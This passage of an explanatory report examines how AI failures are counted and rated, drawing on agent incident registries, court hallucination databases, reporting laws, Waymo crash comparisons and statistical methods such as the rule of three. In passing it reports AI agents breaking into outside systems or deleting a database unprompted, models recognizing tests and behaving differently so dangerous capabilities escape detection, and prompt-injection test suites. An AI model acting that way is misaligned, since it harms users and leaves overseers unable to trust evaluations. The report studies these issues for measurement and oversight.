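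Because of the same problem, the registry's records can't show whether more autonomous agents are more dangerous, though they may well be. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, harm occurred in 54% of those about fully autonomous agents and 8% of those about assistants. But 92% of the assistant records were disclosed flaws or demonstrations, compared with 44% of the records about fully autonomous agents. Among failures with no attacker, harm occurred in all four assistant records and in 13 of the 16 about fully autonomous agents.

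Kumar and colleagues decline to calculate failure rates because they don't know how many agents were running or how many tasks went well, and companies seldom report attacks that their safeguards stopped. One security research site was the main source for 75 of the 336 records, so a single prolific researcher can change the totals.

The registry was produced by employees of a company that sells security products for AI agents, which gives the company an interest in making agents look dangerous. They refused to turn the records into a rate, which goes against that interest. The registry leaves out systems that only rank people or decide who is eligible, so it does not cover biased welfare scores.

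### Failures that set off no alarm

The first filter, detection, is the hardest to study because nobody can list unnoticed failures. The closest substitute is to study failures that people found late. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) collected 36 incidents from court papers, regulators' files, company reports and the press. In 19 of them (53%), no monitoring alarm went off, and people learned of the failure from a complaint, an audit or a manual check.

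None of the four infrastructure failures was silent, because ordinary monitoring detects a server that stops responding. The same monitoring would miss a chatbot that invents a refund policy, because the chatbot still responds on time and without a technical error. Air Canada's chatbot invented such a policy for a grieving passenger, and a tribunal held the airline liable.

The 53% figure is rough. Even if the 36 incidents were a random sample, which they were not, the margin of error would run from about 37% to 68%. Five of the silent cases were failures of the monitoring itself, which Bajaj treats as silent by definition. Without them, the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. The sources also include the inquiry into the British Post Office's Horizon system, which was accounting software, not AI.

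Bajaj alone labelled the incidents. A second person checked the type of failure for 20 of them and agreed every time, but did not check whether an alarm had gone off. The paper's abstract mentions 50 real incidents, but 14 of them were invented composites. Bajaj leaves those 14 out of the 53% figure.

The true share of silent failures could easily be higher, because the collection includes only failures that were eventually discovered. Failures that set off alarms are more likely to be noticed, so any collection of known failures will tend to overrepresent them.

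### Invented citations in court

Courts provide an unusually good test of what a list of incidents can show, because judges often publish what went wrong. Damien Charlotin, who teaches law and AI in Paris, keeps a database of legal decisions about filings that contained invented material. It had 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

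Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on AI-invented material. For a false citation to be listed, a judge or an opponent must notice it, the judge must connect it with AI and write about it, and Charlotin must find the decision. If the parties settle first, the error probably never enters the list.

Even careful collectors get different totals. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reported that in early June 2026 Charlotin had 1,058 American cases, while the legal research services Lexis and Westlaw had flagged 889 and 797. The highest count is about a third above the lowest. In Britain, a barrister's list reached 100 cases in October, but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

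Charlotin's list has grown quickly. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported 129 cases around May 2025, and Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) reported 719 in January 2026. Because a running total can only go up, the number of new cases in each period is more informative. That number also rose steeply at first, and there are three main explanations.

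One possible reason for the growth in cases is that more people use AI for legal work. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. That increase is too small to explain the growth by itself, but the associates may also use AI more often than before. The survey also doesn't cover people who represent themselves, who account for about 60% of the American cases.

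Another explanation is better detection. After the first scandals, judges and opposing lawyers had more reason to check citations, and more people knew to send cases to Charlotin, who also finds cases through targeted searches and automated tools.

The last possibility is that AI now makes more errors per use. This is the least likely of the three, since hallucination has become less common in general. The list isn't enough to rule it out, because nobody knows how many court filings people write with AI or how many of those contain errors.

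In 2026 the trend reversed. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, which is plausible, but some of the fall may be temporary because cases reach the list late. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, yet the list had only 719 in January. Charlotin therefore seems to have added roughly 200 older cases since then, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow too.

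The errors may also be getting harder to see. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a federal appeals court, which said in February that the errors are now often false quotations and misstatements of law. Checking that a cited case exists won't expose these. If they replaced invented cases one for one, the list would shrink even though courts were misled just as often.

Checking documents directly avoids much of the uncertainty in incident records. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and estimated that 146,932 of the citations added in 2025 were hallucinated. Journals and preprint sites had caught only a fraction of them. A similar audit of court filings could show whether errors in them are really falling.

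*How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (Lawyer Ex Machina, 2026) describes a more modest proposal that would require American courts to report every AI-related sanction to a central office. This would find the cases that Charlotin misses, but fabricated citations that judges don't notice would still go unrecorded.

### What the law requires companies to report

Mandatory reporting could increase disclosure, since companies have little reason to publicize their failures. The EU and California have the main laws specific to AI. Other rules cover particular products, such as medical devices and self-driving cars.

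| Law | Who must report | What they must report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and the organizations that use the systems | Serious incidents | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office |
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | Developers of the most powerful models | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services |

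High-risk systems under the EU law include many used in hiring, credit and policing. A serious incident is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers must normally report one within 15 days of learning of it, and sooner in the gravest cases.

The duty for high-risk systems was due to begin in August 2026, but in May EU negotiators provisionally agreed to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027 for most uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

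California's law took effect in January 2026 and is narrower. It covers deaths or injuries that result from the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, harm from catastrophic risks, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law would probably not have required Anthropic to report the four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems, because nobody was injured. New York will have a similar law from 2027.

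The public will see little of this reporting. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU law doesn't require authorities to combine or publish the reports. California keeps individual reports confidential, but from 2027 its emergency office must publish an anonymized summary each year.

The laws also do little to solve the detection problem. In the EU, a hiring tool's breach of discrimination law could count as a serious incident, but the provider can't report bias it hasn't found. Few, if any, of Charlotin's cases would fall under either law.

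### Finding causes and preventing repeats

An incident record can be useful even if it doesn't show how often incidents happen. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA warns users of its voluntary aviation reporting system not to estimate the total frequency of events from the reports. A single report can still reveal, for example, two switches that pilots confuse, and an airline can fix the switches without knowing how often pilots confuse them.

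Incident records can improve tests by revealing failures the tests don't cover. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents. Every test involves an attacker who plants instructions for the agent to read, but 92 of the registry's records describe failures with no attacker. A company that relied on those tests alone would not check whether its agent might delete a database unprompted.

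Stanford CIS, a law and technology research centre, found that the party submitting invented citations is usually the plaintiff. This pattern could help courts decide whom to warn, but it doesn't prove that plaintiffs are more careless. They may use AI more or file more of the documents that cite cases.

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the best-known American case, shows both the value and the limits of a public record. The judge fined two lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and attached one of the fake cases to the ruling as an example. Lexis and Westlaw then loaded the fake case's text into their databases as if it were real. They soon removed it, and both now put warnings on rulings that contain false citations and avoid linking to those citations. UNC Law Library found that only one other court has cited the fake case since, in a ruling that disciplined a lawyer.

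Publicity did much less to change how lawyers behave. *Mata* became famous almost immediately, yet Charlotin has since found more than 2,000 further cases. An incident record seems to prevent repeats best when someone who controls the system, such as a legal publisher, can make a change that protects every user.

An incident database gives a minimum for the amount of harm once duplicates and unproven claims are removed. It can't rank companies by safety, because companies that investigate and publish their failures will have more entries than those that don't. A hospital that chose the supplier with the fewest recorded incidents might be choosing the one that looks least carefully for failures.

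## How failure rates in real use are estimated

Incident databases can't give a failure rate because they don't record how much each system is used. But researchers can calculate a crash rate for Waymo's self-driving cars in the United States, because companies must report crashes to the government and Waymo also publishes how many miles its cars drive. The same calculation would work for chatbots, but outsiders can seldom get the data.

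### How much a record without failures proves

If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. When no failures are seen, the 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, because at any higher failure rate a record with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time.

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

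p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A system with no failures in 300 trials could still fail 1% of the time.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the think tank RAND, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 0.0000000109). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

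Measuring a death rate takes much more driving than ruling out a high one. To estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Injuries are far more common, so a few million miles can be enough to show that self-driving cars injure people less often than human drivers do.

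By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. But that distance is enough only if nobody dies. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it doesn't think its cars have driven enough miles. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies self-driving cars, said in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that it would take a billion miles to know.

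Waymo has also simulated how its software would have handled real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This kind of simulation tests the software only on crashes that humans caused, so it can't reveal new kinds of crash that the software might cause.

### Waymo's crashes and human drivers' crashes

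Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas. The comparison covers ordinary streets but not freeways, and counts every crash regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

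Waymo's most impressive figure is its calculation that its cars had 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about three crashes instead of 58. With only three crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%. The figure for all injuries is more precise because it is based on about 180 Waymo crashes.

To estimate the human injury rate, Waymo starts with police records from the areas where it operates and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It then raises that rate because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. That correction is uncertain, but without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

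Crash rates also depend on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 instead of the 3.3 would make its cars look almost twice as bad as they are.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. The researchers started with 1,692 federal crash records from several companies for 2021 to 2024, which came to 977 incidents after they removed duplicates. They then excluded cases in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road, or there was no real crash, such as when a car ran over small debris.

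The researchers read the written accounts of the remaining 736 incidents and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%. Comparing the raw federal count with police records would therefore mean comparing many scratches and bumps with much more serious crashes by human drivers.

In about 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that a reasonable person would report, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case, and they counted every "maybe" against the cars.

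IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, it was 4% higher. Waymo's own estimate for San Francisco is 90% fewer injury crashes. The two San Francisco estimates cover different kinds of crash and use different groups of human drivers for comparison. IIHS included drivers in Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo gave more weight to the busier streets its cars use.

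None of the companies' driverless cars had a fatal crash in the IIHS data, but this is weak evidence that they have fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would average about 1.1 fatal crashes in the 50 million miles Waymo's cars drove, and would have none about a third of the time.

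Waymo's cars also often travel empty, so there are fewer people to injure. The car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, and 81% of those caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with passengers. Waymo replies that airbag deployments fell about as much as injuries did, and airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car. Empty seats therefore probably explain only a small part of the drop in injuries.

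Miles driven without a passenger also add to the mileage used to calculate the crash rate. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, for example, it would have 1.34 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger, twice the published rate but still well below 3.77.

Studies using other methods reached similar conclusions. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covered 56.7 million miles, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that the largest reduction in that study was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Research based on insurance claims also found large reductions. There is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure people less often than the average driver in the cities and on the streets where they have driven, but this evidence doesn't extend to other companies' cars.

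### Which human drivers to compare with

The average driver is a low standard in one respect, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues note that having fewer crashes than humans doesn't by itself make a car "safe", but they regard the average as a fair baseline for asking whether robotaxis improve on present traffic. A sober, attentive driver would be a different baseline, but nobody records how many miles such people drive.

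Self-driving cars can also be compared with newer human-driven cars, which have better safety equipment. Research by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall, and still 90% fewer than recent models.

The most disputed baseline is professional drivers, whom robotaxis would replace. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* compared Waymo's national record with that of New York's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts. Waymo had about 67% fewer injury crashes per mile. But Gothamist reported that the researchers put Waymo's rate of fatal or serious-injury crashes at 1.5 times that of the New York drivers.

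That result is weak evidence against Waymo. The researchers cite discrepancies in the city's data on serious crashes by for-hire vehicles. Open Plans also describes New York's for-hire vehicles as 14 times safer than the city's average driver. A gap that large between two groups of human drivers could mean that the two sets of records define a serious injury differently. Comparing Phoenix with Manhattan is also a problem, because Manhattan's slower traffic makes a crash less likely to kill. City Journal, a magazine that favours robotaxis, used the report's own data to argue that they are safer than professional drivers.

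If a robotaxi replaces an Uber, it would still be useful to compare it with the Uber driver. Waymo agrees but says that no public data include both crashes and miles for such drivers across a wide range of outcomes. A city that licenses taxis could collect those data from the companies.

### What companies must report about crashes

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required crash reports since 2021 under an order that covers 106 companies. The order applies if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. The rules distinguish automated driving, in which the car does all the driving, from driver assistance, in which a person must stay ready to take over.

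| What happened | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, hospital treatment or an opened airbag, or the crash struck a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needed towing, with none of the above | Report within five days | No report |
| Only lesser damage to property | Report the next month if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle | No report |

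These thresholds date from June 2025. Before then, companies operating automated cars had to report damage of any amount, so a fall in reports after that date could come entirely from the new rules.

Consumer Reports objected that the order no longer covers driver-assistance crashes that were reportable only because a vehicle was towed. A crash can leave a car undrivable without setting off an airbag or sending anyone to hospital, so regulators may miss some serious failures of these systems.

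The larger gap is that the order doesn't require anyone to report mileage. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA expects about 5,400 crash reports a year for automated driving and 3,700 for driver assistance. These counts don't show that automated driving is more dangerous, because the reporting thresholds differ and mileage needn't be reported. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that crash counts depend on both a system's behaviour and how much, and where, people use it.

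In May 2026, NHTSA declined to add mileage to its crash-reporting order. The agency describes the order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies, and argues that collecting total mileage would change the program's focus and add to its burden. It can still ask for mileage when it investigates a company. This is a reasonable defence of the order's original purpose, since one crash report can reveal a faulty brake. But robotaxi companies already know how far their cars have driven, so reporting one figure a month for each city should take little extra work.

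Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require that, with separate figures for driving with and without a human supervisor. They also warn that researchers can't keep reading every crash report by hand as fleets grow. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), the present rules leave no common standard for judging companies' safety claims. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation and could then reconsider whether to require the figures.

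Without data on miles driven, researchers can still compare the kinds of crash that different cars have, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does. If rear-end collisions made up half of one company's crashes and a quarter of human drivers' crashes, investigators would know to examine that company's rear-end collisions, but not whether its cars crash more often than human drivers do.

### Estimating failures in chatbot conversations

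Testing alone can't rule out rare chatbot failures. By the rule of three, a chatbot with no failures in 3,000 tests could still fail 0.1% of the time. If 0.1% of the 40 million people who ask ChatGPT about their health each day got a dangerous answer, that would be 40,000 people a day. A developer would need three million tests without a failure to show a rate below one in a million.

Developers have far more conversations with users than tests, so they can look for failures in those conversations instead. They take a random sample and run an automated classifier, often another language model, to flag the conversations that seem to contain the failure. The share it flags needs the same kind of correction as an AI grader's marks, based on the classifier's sensitivity (the share of real failures it flags) and specificity (the share of acceptable conversations it doesn't flag).

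If x is the true failure rate, the flagged share combines real failures with false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

Solving for x gives the correction:

x = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier flags 2% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. The true failure rate is (0.02 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01), or about 1.1%. In 100,000 conversations, the classifier would flag 2,000, of which about 1,010 would be real failures and 990 false alarms.

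The answer depends heavily on the specificity:

| Specificity | True failure rate if 2% are flagged |
|---|---|
| 99.5% | 1.7% |
| 99.0% | 1.1% |
| 98.5% | 0.6% |
| 98.0% | 0% |

Human experts have to measure the specificity by checking conversations themselves. If they checked 1,000 acceptable conversations and found that the classifier had wrongly flagged ten of them, the estimated specificity would be 99%, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 98.2% to 99.5%. The true failure rate could then be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.7%, even if the developer had run the classifier on a hundred million conversations.

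When a developer reports a very low rate, the main concern becomes missed cases rather than false alarms, which can only raise the estimate. OpenAI, for example, estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed political bias. If a classifier flags 0.01% of answers but catches only a fifth of the biased ones, the true rate could be as high as 0.05%. The most useful figure for OpenAI to publish alongside its estimate is the share of known biased answers that its classifier catches.

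The rule of three also sets the upper limit too low when a search misses failures. If a search of n records finds no failures but would catch only three in four, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 4/n. Anthropic's first search for cases in which its models had broken into real systems missed one of the four incidents now known.

Some failures can't be detected from the conversation alone. A classifier can recognize an insult from the text, but it can't recognize an invented court case without looking it up or determine whether a patient followed bad advice. Developers can therefore estimate how often a chatbot is rude much more easily than how often it misleads or harms someone.

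Readers also need to know whether an estimate is per conversation or per user, because the same data can produce very different figures. If 0.1% of conversations contain a failure, someone who has 200 conversations a year has about an 18% chance of encountering at least one failure in that year (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰), assuming failures are independent.

Outsiders can check Waymo's numbers more easily than a chatbot developer's. Waymo publishes its miles by area and a list of crashes that researchers can match with government records, although Waymo counts the miles itself. Only the developer holds a chatbot's conversations, and publishing them would expose users' private information. An outside auditor could label a random sample of conversations under a confidentiality agreement and publish the classifier's sensitivity and specificity. METR's access to Anthropic's incident records is a precedent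 for outside access, but it covers particular incidents, not ordinary use.

### Why test results may not predict real use

Test questions often differ from the questions users ask. Suppose a chatbot gets 1% of easy questions wrong and 20% of hard ones. A test with equal numbers of each would give an error rate of 10.5%. If only 5% of users' questions were hard, the rate in use would be about 2%. A developer that knows the mix of users' questions can reweight its test results to match, much as Waymo reweights human drivers' crashes by neighbourhood, but outsiders usually don't know the mix.

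Leaked test answers in the training data make a model look better than it is. If a model has memorized 300 of 1,000 questions and can answer 70% of the others, it will score 79%. Users ask questions that weren't on the test, so they will see errors 30% of the time instead of 21%. Testers can check for this by writing new questions of the same difficulty and keeping them private. A much lower score on the new questions suggests that the old answers had leaked.

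Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, can also make tests underestimate failure rates. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of real tasks but recognizes 80% of tests and always follows the rule in those. The measured rate will be 0.2%, a fifth of the true one, and running more tests of the same kind won't correct the error. Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

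Tests can also overestimate failure rates. A model that takes a harmful action because it recognizes a simulation, as Anthropic's newer models may have done, might behave better on a real network. Evaluation awareness therefore makes test results less informative, and the estimated failure rate could be too high or too low. Testers can reduce the problem by building tests from real tasks and comparing the results with a sample of actual use.

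Test results can differ greatly from performance in real work. When Naam compared benchmark scores with OpenAI's internal records, the estimated task lengths differed by a factor of 33. The comparison covers technical work, so that figure doesn't apply to other uses, such as asking a chatbot about a rash.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) treats evidence about a system as expiring when the model, its tools or the documents it searches change. Suppose a developer releases a new version every month and each passes 3,000 tests without a failure. Pooling a year's results gives 36,000 tests and an upper limit of 0.008% on the failure rate, but that limit holds only if all the versions fail at about the same rate. The latest version's tests alone give a limit of 0.1%.

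Waymo pools the miles driven by different versions of its software. It argues that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each, and that most of the miles are recent. Pooling is sensible for measuring Waymo's overall effect on safety, but it could hide one bad release among several good ones.

### Clustered failures

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, and often they aren't. Repeated runs show whether an agent is consistent, but they add less information about new tasks than the same number of runs on different tasks would. Suppose a tester reaches 3,000 trials by asking 300 questions ten times each. If a chatbot always gives the same kind of answer to the same question, the tester has only 300 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 1% instead of 0.1%.

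Failures in real use also cluster. A faulty update can cause hundreds of errors in one afternoon, and a flooded street can cause errors in every self-driving car that reaches it. Pan and colleagues measured clustering in California's records of disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019. A disengagement occurs when a car leaves self-driving mode, for example because a test driver takes over.

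| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate for the distance it drove, because it drove much further than the others. Pony AI had the fewest disengagements, but its rate was nearly three times Waymo's.

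If disengagements were independent and their underlying rate followed a steady trend, the variance of the monthly counts around that trend would be predictable. Waymo's counts had about 2.03 times that variance, so the margin of error, which grows with the square root of the variance, should be about 1.4 times as wide. With this correction, Waymo's 2% monthly improvement, which had looked borderline significant, could easily be due to chance. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remained statistically significant.

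These old figures are weak evidence of how the companies' cars perform today. They also count disengagements rather than crashes, and a cautious test driver may take over when the car would have coped. The method still applies to chatbots and agents. A developer that reports a 2% monthly fall in errors should show that its error counts don't normally vary by more than that.

### Severity and human error

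A failure rate gives every failure the same weight. Pan and colleagues instead weight failures by severity, but warn that most failures of AI agents are harmless and a few are catastrophic. In that case, the average severity depends mostly on the few catastrophic failures, which a test is unlikely to include.

If two agents each pay a million invoices, one might make 100 errors that cost $10 each, for a total of $1,000, while the other makes ten errors, nine of which cost $10 and one $100,000. The second agent fails a tenth as often but loses about 100 times as much. A trial of 100,000 payments would probably include about one of the second agent's errors, most likely a $10 one, and the agent would look excellent.

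Waymo accounts for severity by publishing separate rates for different crash outcomes, which is clearer than a single weighted score. In 41% of the collisions it reported with other vehicles or objects, a vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile an hour. A rate that combined these with serious crashes would mostly reflect minor collisions. A chatbot developer could similarly report incorrect dates separately from incorrect drug doses.

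An AI system's failure rate is easier to interpret when compared with the human error rate on the same task. For example, Med-PaLM's 5.9% rate of potentially harmful answers is less alarming given that the clinicians' rate was 5.7%. A fair comparison uses the same cases and blind marking. People should also have the tools they normally use, because doctors who can't look anything up will seem worse than they would in a clinic.

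The right baseline for a system's error rate depends on what the system replaces. A hospital that uses a chatbot to draft letters should compare it with the staff who would otherwise write them. For someone who asks a chatbot for legal advice because they can't afford a lawyer, the alternative may be a web search or no advice at all. An error rate that would be unacceptable in a law firm might still be an improvement for that person, as long as the chatbot doesn't make them more confident in a wrong answer.

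### What a registry with exposure would record

Pan and colleagues argue that AI reliability is hard to measure mainly because suitable records are lacking, and that established statistical methods would work if the records existed. They call for a repository that links each failure to the amount of use and the conditions in which it happened.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exposure, such as miles, hours of work or tool calls | Turns a count into a rate |
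| Versions of the model and its tools, and the system's settings | Shows which system the rate describes |
| The environment and any connections to other agents | Helps separate a harder job from a worse system |
| Severity | Keeps small errors from hiding serious ones |
| What the agent did, including its reasoning and tool calls | Helps find the cause |
| The correction | Allows a comparison before and after the repair |

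Someone also has to define a failure before collecting the data, or a company could decide afterwards that an embarrassing event didn't count.

Suppose an airline's AI agent issues 40 wrong refunds in 80,000 attempts. After the airline changes the agent's instructions, it issues 30 in 150,000. The number of wrong refunds has fallen by 25%, but the rate has fallen by 60%, from 0.05% to 0.02%. If the airline had also changed the model that week, it would have needed a record of both changes to tell which one had helped.

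An agent's software can log tool calls automatically, so exposure should be easier to record than it is for human work. Privacy is a harder problem, because a full record of an agent's actions may contain customers' messages. Pan and colleagues suggest protecting the sensitive content while keeping enough detail to reconstruct the event. Companies may also have commercial reasons to keep their failure rates private, as most self-driving companies do with their mileage.

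Measuring exposure corrects only the denominator of the failure rate. A wrong refund that nobody notices still won't be counted as a failure. The airline could estimate how many it misses by having staff check a random sample of the refunds that seemed to go well. If they checked 3,000 and found no errors, the rule of three would put the rate of unnoticed errors at no more than about 0.1%. That upper limit is five times the rate the airline had recorded.
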